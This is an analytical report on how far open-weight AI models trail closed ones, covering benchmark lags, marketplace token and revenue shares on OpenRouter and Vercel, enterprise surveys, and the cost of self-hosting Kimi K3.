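The most common complaint is that developers tune their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models* examines this with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, meaning that the questions are not openly available. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and measures the lag in months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. On both kinds, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by the time of the analysis, which predates Kimi K3.

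Tuning is a likely reason for the difference, but the testing may also account for some of it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through hosts that promise not to store data, and some hosts run the models badly without anyone noticing. Two of the private benchmarks may also favour closed developers, because OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems and the ARC puzzles have passed through companies' APIs during testing. The true lag on unfamiliar work could therefore be shorter than 8 to 10 months, though it is probably longer than public scores imply.

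Even private benchmarks cover only the tasks that someone has thought to test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that this favours open-weight models. The leading closed developers are pushing into accounting, law and health care, where much of the training data is private and good tests are scarce. Developers of open-weight models can keep up on tasks that resemble known benchmarks, partly because they can buy older training material at a discount. In Lambert's view, a single figure for the gap leaves out the work on which they have not kept up. *What comes next with open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that many of the best closed models' improvements seem "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

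Forecasts that rely on closed models having an unmeasured advantage have done poorly, and such an advantage can't be checked. In early 2026, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months and expected it to grow. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter's *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested 3 to 5 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also calls it naive to attribute the Chinese models' success to tuning and considers them genuinely strong.

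One firm's daily use gives Lambert's argument some support. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for its work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around Fable and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

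Cloutier and colleagues also object to drawing one trend through several years of scores. A new benchmark distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones at first, but developers then train for it until all their models score near the top. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divided the history into three eras, called early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era, they used tests from that period to measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. They found that this time roughly halved with each new era. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5.

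The three eras contain only two halvings, and the analysts chose the eras, models and tests with hindsight. Their result is still consistent with a steady lag of about four months, because matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the agentic era. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

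Closed developers may also be further ahead than any public score shows, because they delay releasing their models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, while the public got the similarly capable Fable 5 only in June. Counting from February would increase Amazon Ergo's lag from 175 days to 280. Developers of open-weight models have unpublished models too, but scaling01 believes US companies test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

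A customer cannot use an unreleased model, so the public lag is the right measure of usefulness. It is a worse measure of competitiveness, because a developer can use its unreleased model to build the next one. These measures also understate a closed developer's lead when it limits access to its best model.

### Whether withholding weights produces the lead

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27, so it counted as a closed model for eleven days before it counted as an open-weight one. The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore depends on which companies publish their weights, and companies decide that partly based on how good their models are. If leading companies tend to withhold their weights, as Habibi's data suggest, closed models will be ahead on average even if withholding weights does nothing to improve them.

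In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model, which scored 150.0. That gap of about 9 points is larger than the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used about 13 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as to train gpt-oss-120b.

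A company's closed models are not always better than its open-weight ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of a Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba had published in July.

Withholding weights could still create a lead indirectly, by bringing in money for research. That money mainly buys computing power, which Epoch AI considers the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier (*Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Poorer developers might compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch expects little net advantage from the first two, since richer developers can also invent and copy. It thinks training on outputs could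 offset a severalfold gap in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

It is harder to establish whether closed models fund this computing power. Interconnects argues that strong open-weight models reduce closed developers' profit margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes investors value them less. By the same argument, a leading developer would hurt its own funding by publishing its weights. But Epoch notes that research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, so investors must be covering part of the cost. If they invest because they expect the models to be scarce and lucrative, keeping weights secret helps to fund research before it has earned a profit. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much investment depends on that expectation.

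Having money and keeping weights closed has not put every developer ahead of open-weight competitors. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked developers by their best models and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Z.ai fifth, with its open-weight GLM-5.2. Meta and Google came sixth and seventh with closed models, although both have enormous income from other businesses. Interconnects suggests that catching up is cheaper than inventing, and that Chinese developers could put more of their computing power into training because they had fewer customers to serve.

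Interconnects (2026) points out that a closed developer can design the model, the software around it and the machines that run it to work together, whereas an open-weight model has to work on many different systems. This control is a technical advantage, but a developer can get much of it without keeping its weights secret. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, sell subscriptions to their own coding services even though anyone can download the models.

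Openness also doesn't easily explain the gap between US and Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, or China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but on December 3 Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice Kimi's lag of 93 days.

A likelier explanation is that the strongest US developers withhold their best models, while several of the strongest Chinese ones publish theirs. According to Interconnects, the Chinese developers originally chose to publish for practical reasons, since they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from customers around San Francisco. *How far behind are open models* found that leaving out every open-weight model from outside China hardly changed the lag after July 2024. Much of the measured lag is therefore the gap between Chinese and US companies. US export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies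 can buy, would hold those companies back whether or not they published their weights.

Meta was about as far behind the frontier with a closed model as it had been with an open-weight one. Llama 3.1 405B, released with its weights in July 2024, trailed the closed frontier by 71 days. Muse Spark, released without its weights in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, just below the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different indexes and Meta had hired heavily between the releases.

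Meta's choice not to publish Muse Spark's weights changed the comparison between open-weight and closed models. The leading closed model at the end of May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model would have been at most about 4 points behind, compared with the average of 8 that Epoch found for the period.

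## Records of use, price and revenue

A developer benefits from a lead of a few months only if customers will pay for it. Several companies sell access to many developers' models through a single connection and publish figures on what their customers use. These figures show which models customers choose when closed and open-weight models are equally easy to reach, and how much they spend on each.

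### What the marketplaces count

Most research on this market uses data from OpenRouter. A programmer connects an application to OpenRouter once and can then send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter forwards each request to a host, a company that runs the chosen model. In late 2025, it charged customers a 5.5% fee when they bought credit. Its website lists how many tokens each model processes and what each host charges. Vercel, which runs websites and applications for software teams, offers a similar service called AI Gateway. Vercel published the first of its monthly reports, the *AI Gateway production index*, in May 2026.

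Both companies' records cover only a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running language models. Its figures exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and contracts that large companies sign directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. The records also understate how useful copies are, because OpenRouter has no record of copies that a bank or hospital runs on its own machines, and Nagle and Yue left out models that customers had fine-tuned.

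Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because someone who downloads a model may run it a billion times or never. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) says that downloads were good evidence of developers' interest but left it unclear whether developers would use the models in finished products.

Marketplace customers are also unusually willing to switch. They chose a service built to make models interchangeable, and on Vercel's gateway a customer can change models by editing one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four of these teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months.

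Firms in general have switched between models less than marketplace customers have. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng found that more than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month up to mid-2025. Most of those that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one. The difficulty of switching therefore explains less of a closed model's success in keeping customers on a marketplace than it would elsewhere.

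### Most of the tokens and nearly all of the money

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. They estimated each model's revenue by multiplying its tokens by the lowest price any host charged, since a customer could always pick that host. To compare quality, they linked each model to its scores on tests of science, coding and conversation. The spelling of model names varies between the websites, so they looked for exact matches first, then near matches, and then checked the results.

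Open models processed 21% of the tokens on average and earned 4% of the revenue. Their price, weighted by use, was about a sixth of the closed models' price. The revenue split follows almost entirely from the other two figures. If closed models have 80% of the tokens and charge six times as much, their share of revenue is

(80 × 6) ÷ (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) = 480 ÷ 500 = 96%

In the week of September 14, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter. DeepSeek's models brought in $76,000, the most among the open models. Yet the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

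An average of this kind mixes strong and weak models. Demirer and colleagues compared models of equal quality and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. Even so, the open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%. It rose until August 2025 and then fell.

Demirer and colleagues confirmed many of their findings with records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service where companies buy access to models. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft. On both Azure and OpenRouter, at least 90% of tokens were processed by models that scored far below the best model on tests. Programmers tended to use models near the frontier, but people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. So in 2025, customers were choosing closed models for a lot of work that didn't need a frontier model.

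Azure is a useful check because its customers had not sought out a service for switching between developers. But it cannot confirm Anthropic's dominance, because Azure began selling Anthropic's models only after the study period.

Competition among hosts probably explains part of the price gap. In 2025, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. The number of hosts in Demirer and colleagues' data rose from 27 to 90 during the year, and most served open models.

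Developers can charge a high price for an open-weight model or a low price for a closed one. In July 2026, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 sold on Vercel's gateway at more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token. OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano sold for a sixth of the gateway's average price, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash sold for a sixteenth. The gap between the average prices of open-weight and closed models therefore depends partly on which models each group of developers sells.

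### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" when an open one scores higher and costs less. For example, a closed model that scores 70 and costs $5 per million tokens is dominated by an open one that scores 75 and costs $1. Many customers chose dominated models in 2025, even though open models were better on both measures.

Nagle and Yue simulated customers moving all their work from closed models to open ones wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Customers on OpenRouter would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of their total spending there, depending on how the simulation paired the models.

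Nagle and Yue then applied the middle of this range, about 71%, to the whole market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated the market at $35.1 billion for 2025, which gives

$35.1 billion × 0.707 ≈ $24.8 billion

The result depends on the estimated size of the market. Nagle and Yue's range runs from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The top figure is 80% of a $60.4 billion market, an estimate based on OpenAI's API revenue. Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving existing users of open models to closed ones, and valued that existing use at only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

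Nagle and Yue point out that this doesn't prove buyers were making a mistake. They treat the forgone savings as a measure of how much buyers value things not reflected in prices and test scores, such as a supplier they trust or not having to rebuild software around a new model. Some buyers may also avoid foreign models. The data can't separate these motives from ignorance of the alternatives.

A small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in price when a person has to check the work. Say a task costs $6 on a closed model and $1 on an open one. If the employee who checks it costs $100 an hour, the $5 saving pays for three minutes of their time. A firm that expects the open model to add four minutes of staff time per task is better off with the closed model, even if the open one has the better test score.

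The test scores may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. Nagle and Yue used some public tests, and open-weight models trail by more on private tests than on public ones. Some of the closed models that looked dominated in 2025 may therefore have been better at unfamiliar work than their open rivals. Price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. But an open model at a sixth of the price would have to use six times as many tokens to cost as much, so differences in token use are unlikely to close the price gap by themselves.

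The boldest step is extending the result from 1% of the market to all of it. Nagle and Yue argue that this is conservative, because OpenRouter attracts people who like trying alternatives, and customers elsewhere probably neglect open models even more. That seems right for sales through APIs. But big companies that deal directly with a closed developer may get discounts, and would then save less by switching to open models than OpenRouter's prices suggest.

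### How buyers respond to price

Economists measure how demand responds to price with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Two studies of OpenRouter's data report very different elasticities. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at just above 1. The earlier *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens, reports 0.05 to 0.07. If these elasticities held for large price changes, a seller that cut its price to an eighth would sell at least eight times as much by the first estimate and only about 13% more by the second.

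The larger figure applies to companies that host and sell the same model. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day changes in prices across these hosts, which keeps the model's quality constant. When one host lowers its price by 10%, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 10%. Some of those sales come from other hosts, so total use of the model must rise by a smaller percentage. The economists therefore doubt that lower prices would increase total spending in the short run.

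That response is weak for what is nominally the same product, but hosts differ in speed and reliability, and customers may care about both. Software also makes some of the choices. Nagle and Yue mention that OpenRouter by default considers price when it spreads requests among a model's hosts, so a cheaper host can gain business without any customer noticing the price.

The smaller figure comes from comparing different models. A model that costs 10% less than another gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use on average. But expensive models are usually better, and their quality attracts roughly as many customers as their price puts off, so the small difference doesn't mean that customers ignore prices. If Anthropic halved the price of its best model and changed nothing else, use could rise by far more than this comparison implies.

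The two estimates are compatible, but neither predicts what would happen if a closed developer published its weights. The number of sellers would rise from one or two to perhaps twenty, and the model's price could fall by much more than hosts' prices change from day to day. Some customers would also start running the model privately, and no marketplace could count them.

### The reversal of 2026

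Open-weight models overtook closed ones in tokens processed on Vercel's gateway during 2026. Their share rose from 11% in April to 29% in June (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and reached 56% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). On a single record day, August 22, it was 62%. Constellation Research put the average for the two months up to that day at about half. By October the share was above 70% (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026).

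The open-weight share of tokens also rose on OpenRouter, from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the company's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

Spending moved too, but not nearly as far.

| Marketplace and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price as a multiple of the open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
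| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | 10 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 9% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | just over 25% | 8 to 10 |

The last column follows from the two before it. For August, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, divided the closed models' spending per token by the open-weight models':

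(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8

Mozilla's 2026 report also puts open models' share of revenue at 4%, the same share Nagle and Yue found for mid-2025. Mozilla's figure may be based on 2025 data too. By August 2026, open models' share was above 4% on both marketplaces.

These spending shares are also biased. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures ignore discounts. Databricks, which publishes similar figures for thousands of companies, also uses list prices and warns that the result is not what it bills. Vercel's monthly shares count only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and only when they run their own models. This excludes spending on Alibaba's models, or on Kimi K3 from a host other than Moonshot, so the true open-weight share is somewhat higher. On OpenRouter, by contrast, part of the money spent on open-weight models goes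 to hosts that did not develop them.

Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell the most, from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Much of the change was in personal assistants and other consumer products. Google lost spending too, but hardly any of it went to DeepSeek, whose tokens are so cheap that its share of spending barely changed.

Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending that month. Their newest models handled the kind of long tasks that customers had previously given to closed models, and sold at prices well above DeepSeek's. This fits the theory that better open-weight models can reduce closed developers' income, but the sums were still small. Moonshot received 2.3% of the gateway's spending in July, compared with 65% for Anthropic.

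Anthropic held that share with 30% of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times everyone else's. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the revenue. Anthropic has no very cheap model, so customers who want to cut costs sharply have to use another developer's models. Many evidently did so for simple work and kept paying Anthropic for harder work.

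#### What a token is worth

Token counts from 2025 and 2026 are not equivalent measures of work, because AI agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at each step, so the model processes the same text dozens or hundreds of times. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from software whose behavior suggested a person was using it.

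Repeated text is cheap because hosts can store the model's earlier processing of it. According to OpenRouter, new input costs nearly eight times as much as stored input, and output costs 28 times as much. In the week of November 9, the price per million tokens was $0.12 for agent use and $0.41 for human use. A developer whose model suits long, repetitive agent work can therefore gain a much larger share of tokens than of valuable work.

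One model can also have a large effect on the total. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, 2026, a single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Only two of the ten, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, came from the leading closed developers. The listed version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is free to use, so its 4.6 trillion tokens brought in no revenue. Use of Tencent's Hy4 flash, which was new that month, fell 65% in a week.

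#### Growth rather than retreat

A falling share does not mean that customers used closed models less. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models' part of this was

5.4 trillion × 69% ≈ 3.7 trillion, then 250 trillion × 22% = 55 trillion

Their use grew about 15-fold while their share fell by two-thirds. Open-weight use grew more than 100-fold.

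Closed models' revenue grew as well. Spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, when closed models still received nearly three-quarters of it. Even if they had received all of it in January, their revenue there would have grown about sixfold. Some of this growth came from OpenRouter attracting customers, so it overstates the growth of the market. But it shows that open-weight models were mostly used for additional work on OpenRouter.

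The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 over the same months (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026)). Most of the fall came from changes in how customers used models, and a smaller part came from developers' price cuts. Vercel found the same in July, when the average price per token on its gateway dropped by 13.6% but would have stayed about level if customers had kept June's mix of models. So closed developers had not had to match open-weight prices on the work they kept.

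Nagle and Yue found customers neglecting cheap and capable models in 2025, but within a year those customers, or new ones, were using such models for most of their tokens. Some of the neglect was probably delay while people learned about the models and adapted their software. But the models had also improved, and agents had created a huge amount of price-sensitive work that hardly existed when Nagle and Yue collected their data. The growth in spending on closed models suggests that relatively few customers abandoned them in the way the simulation assumed.

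### What withholding weights costs

A closed developer can gain token share without publishing its weights. OpenAI's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 10.3% in June to 12.8% in July, and GPT-5-Nano, its least expensive GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the increase in volume. Google might likewise have kept more of its consumer business with a cheaper closed model. The loss of token share is better evidence that some closed models cost too much for simple work than that customers object to closed weights.

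Vercel's counting method supports this reading. Its open-weight share covers requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others answered on their own service, so these customers were buying from the developer, as they would from OpenAI, and not using copies. The freedom to copy may still have mattered to them, since they could move to another host if DeepSeek raised its prices or shut down. It may also have kept those prices low. But the figures could have been the same if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and charged just as little.

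Revenue records are the strongest evidence in favor of withholding weights. Marketplace customers can leave Anthropic in a minute, yet most of their spending stays with it, which suggests that they are paying for quality. Withholding the weights may not have created that quality, but it lets Anthropic charge for it. If anyone could run Claude, customers could get the same quality from the cheapest host. At August's average prices on Vercel's gateway, a closed developer whose price fell to the open-weight level would need to sell 7.8 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and it would have to pay for the extra computing power. It would also have to make those sales itself while competing with every other host.

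This makes withholding weights look profitable for a developer with a clear lead, as Habibi predicts. The benefit is much less clear for a developer in Google's position in July, with a shrinking share of a market where customers care mainly about price, because the premium that secrecy protects there is small.

Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion is an estimate of what customers could have saved by switching to open models that already existed. Closed weights didn't prevent those savings, so the figure doesn't measure what withholding weights costs customers. That cost is the difference between the price of a closed model and the price that hosts would charge for the same model, which depends on running costs that closed developers keep private. It could be larger or smaller than $24.8 billion, since it would include the best closed models, which have no open substitute.

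Most of such a saving would also come out of the developer's income. The clearer loss is the work that customers would have done at the lower price but don't do at the higher one. Some of it might have gone through a marketplace. The rest would have been done on private machines, at firms that can't send their data to an outside company at any price. Sales records don't include these firms because they never became customers.

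## What developers and firms say they gain and lose

Surveys can reach firms that run models privately and so don't appear in sales records. They also record the reasons people give for choosing open-weight or closed models, though these aren't always the real ones.

### Uses that need a copy

Some customers, such as a bank that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside company, need to hold the weights themselves. A ship at sea or a clinic without a reliable connection can't depend on an API.

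Other customers only need somebody besides the developer to have a copy. If ten hosts offer the same model, a customer who dislikes one host's price, speed or location can switch to another without changing models. A customer of a closed model usually has to change models to change suppliers, and then has to test its software again.

A copy also lets a customer keep one version for as long as it likes. Developers of closed models retire old versions on their own schedule, but an insurer that has spent months checking how a model handles claims may want that same model for five years. If a host dropped an old open-weight model, the insurer could find another host or run the model itself. Anthropic's customers had no such fallback when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for about 20 days in June 2026, as Shrivastava points out in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*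 (2026).

Copies of model weights also matter to people that vendors have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A trade with a few thousand members is in a similar position if no vendor thinks it worthwhile to build a special model for it.

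Fine-tuning is especially useful to companies that sell AI products of their own. Cursor, a US company that makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *美国AI风投报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Cursor used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A host called Fireworks ran the model during training. Cursor could have relied on Claude or GPT, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell rival coding tools, and neither can withdraw or reprice Cursor's own copy of Kimi.

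Few AI developers train existing models further. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that 10% did so in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of these relied on outside partners, as 观察者网 reports in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). These figures don't show whether the fine-tuned models beat closed ones. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same unseen tasks from a customer's own work and include the cost of training and of correcting mistakes.

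Databricks has run part of such a test on general-purpose models, using coding tasks from its own engineers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 completed 93.1% of the tasks. The closed models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89.1%, at average costs of $0.05 and $1.62 per task respectively. A firm may therefore find a general-purpose model that does its work well enough without fine-tuning, and that model could be both cheap and closed.

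### Trying a model and relying on it

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including half who used both. Mozilla generally uses "open" to mean that anyone can download the weights. Among developers who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy, according to Shrivastava.

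Closed models were more likely to reach production, meaning use in a finished application that people rely on. Of the developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was smaller at the pilot stage, at 60% for open models and 65% for closed ones.

These percentages have different bases, because more developers used open models to begin with. As shares of everyone in the survey, they become

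open: 79% × 51% ≈ 40%

closed: 71% × 63% ≈ 45%

The gap between the two kinds of model is 12 points among people who use them but only about 4 points among developers as a whole. Part of the larger gap may exist because anyone can casually try a downloadable model. Someone who tries one briefly and gives it up lowers the production rate for open models without having met any real obstacle.

Production rates rise with company size for closed models but hardly at all for open ones. Among the 954 professional developers in the survey, the rate for closed models rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the problem, large companies would do better with open models too. It concludes that open models lack the surrounding software and services,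 such as tools for hosting a model and moving to a new version.

That is a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. Large companies often want a supplier who will sign a contract and take the blame when something breaks, and a downloaded file comes without one. According to Shrivastava's summary of Mozilla's report, AI projects reached production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% of the time when firms did everything themselves. Firms that buy support may pick easier projects, so the support probably accounts for only some of that difference.

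Developers named a wide range of obstacles to using open models:

| Obstacle | Share of developers naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
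| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

One developer in six complained of poor performance. SlashData stresses that this was among the least common complaints, but it was only ten percentage points behind the most common one. Security worries varied most by region, from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia.

Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Both groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. Developers may therefore be leaving because of the work of keeping a model running rather than high computing costs, even though many complain about those costs.

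### What a free model costs to run

Anyone can download Kimi K3 at no charge, but the model needs more memory than any single chip has. Dugan estimates the memory for the weights alone in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (2026). Each of the 2.8 trillion weights takes up 4 bits, and a byte contains 8 bits:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The real file is about 160 gigabytes larger. That is enough to stop the model from loading on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power. The chip maker AMD got it running on eight of its MI355X chips. The software project vLLM's setup guide for Moonshot AI's model puts the total memory needed at about 1,680 gigabytes and recommends more than one server for production traffic. Owners of older chips need more of them. The guide's configuration for Nvidia's H200 uses 16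 chips in two servers, and Spheron gives 32 as the minimum for the H100.

Dugan works for DigitalOcean, which rents out such servers and also sells access to Kimi K3 by the token. The cheapest suitable server in Dugan's comparison has eight chips at about $4.76 an hour each, or roughly $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. At the API price of $15 per million output tokens, the same money buys

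$27,800 ÷ $15 ≈ 1,850 million tokens a month

To break even, the server would have to produce about 700 tokens per second around the clock. A heavy user might use 50 million tokens a month, which cost at most $750 through the API. Renting a server becomes cheaper than the API at around 40 such users.

Dugan's calculation prices every token as output, the most expensive kind, which favours renting a server. AI agents mostly reread stored text, which costs $0.30 per million tokens through Moonshot's API. If 900,000 of every million tokens are stored input, 80,000 are new input at $3 per million and 20,000 are output, a million tokens cost $0.81 and the break-even point rises to about 34 billion tokens a month. Neither calculation includes the cost of engineers to maintain the server or of a backup server.

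A firm may want its own copy of a model even when the API is cheaper. A hospital with 100 staff who each use 5 million tokens a month would pay at most $7,500 a month for the API. Renting a server to run its own copy would cost about $20,000 a month more, but it would keep patient notes away from the companies that sell access by the token. If the notes may not leave the building, the hospital would have to buy the hardware.

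Fine-tuning a model of this size takes even more memory. The 4-bit format is enough to run Kimi K3, but Dugan says further training needs higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone fill 5.6 terabytes. This may be one reason so many of the firms that fine-tune models use outside partners.

Customers can avoid most of these costs by choosing a smaller model or paying a host. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A host spreads the cost of its servers over many customers. Those customers still benefit from the published weights, because they can change hosts or set up their own servers later. They have to trust the host with their data, much as they would a closed developer, but Dugan notes that many hosts don't store what customers send them.

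### How much work firms give to open-weight models

Menlo Ventures regularly surveys US companies about the models they use, and calls open-weight models "open-source". In mid-2025, 13% of companies' AI workloads used these models, down from 19% six months earlier, according to its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). By November the share was 11%, according to the firm's annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

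In its mid-2025 report, Menlo said demand was weak because open-weight models performed worse and were hard to deploy, and because companies were reluctant to use APIs run by Chinese firms. One respondent first tried Llama and DeepSeek but moved all production work to closed models because the open ones could not keep up. In its November survey, Menlo also blamed Meta for releasing no major update since April to Llama, which was still the most widely used open-weight model among large companies.

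Few developers in the Mozilla survey made these complaints about performance. The results may differ because Menlo's respondents included people who had rejected open-weight models, whereas Mozilla asked about the difficulties of using them. Models also improved a lot between mid-2025 and May 2026.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if companies appear to be abandoning open-weight models. It also backs OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many different models. In mid-2025 Menlo reported that open-weight models were 9 to 12 months behind closed ones, but Epoch put the average lag at only three months for the period up to October 2025. Menlo calculates the shares from what respondents say about their own work, gives larger companies more weight, and checks the results against published accounts where it can, which leaves room for judgement.

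The fall from 13% to 11% may not be a real change. The mid-2025 survey covered 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large enterprises, while the November survey covered 495 enterprise decision-makers. A different mix of respondents could easily move the result by two points.

The trend has since reversed. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending by September 2026. Their share of spending had been 6% a year earlier. It fell because open-weight models became much cheaper, averaging $0.13 per million tokens compared with $0.70 for closed models, as 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo surveyed about 400 decision-makers, who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending (SaaStr, *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year*, 2026).

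Companies' reluctance to use Chinese models also faded. Tully and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that Chinese models made up about a tenth of enterprises' use of open-weight models. By September 2026, Chinese models received 89% of the money that US companies spent on open-weight models, and Kimi alone received 61%. A company that objects to sending data to a Chinese firm can run the firm's model itself or use an American host, but only because the firm published the weights.

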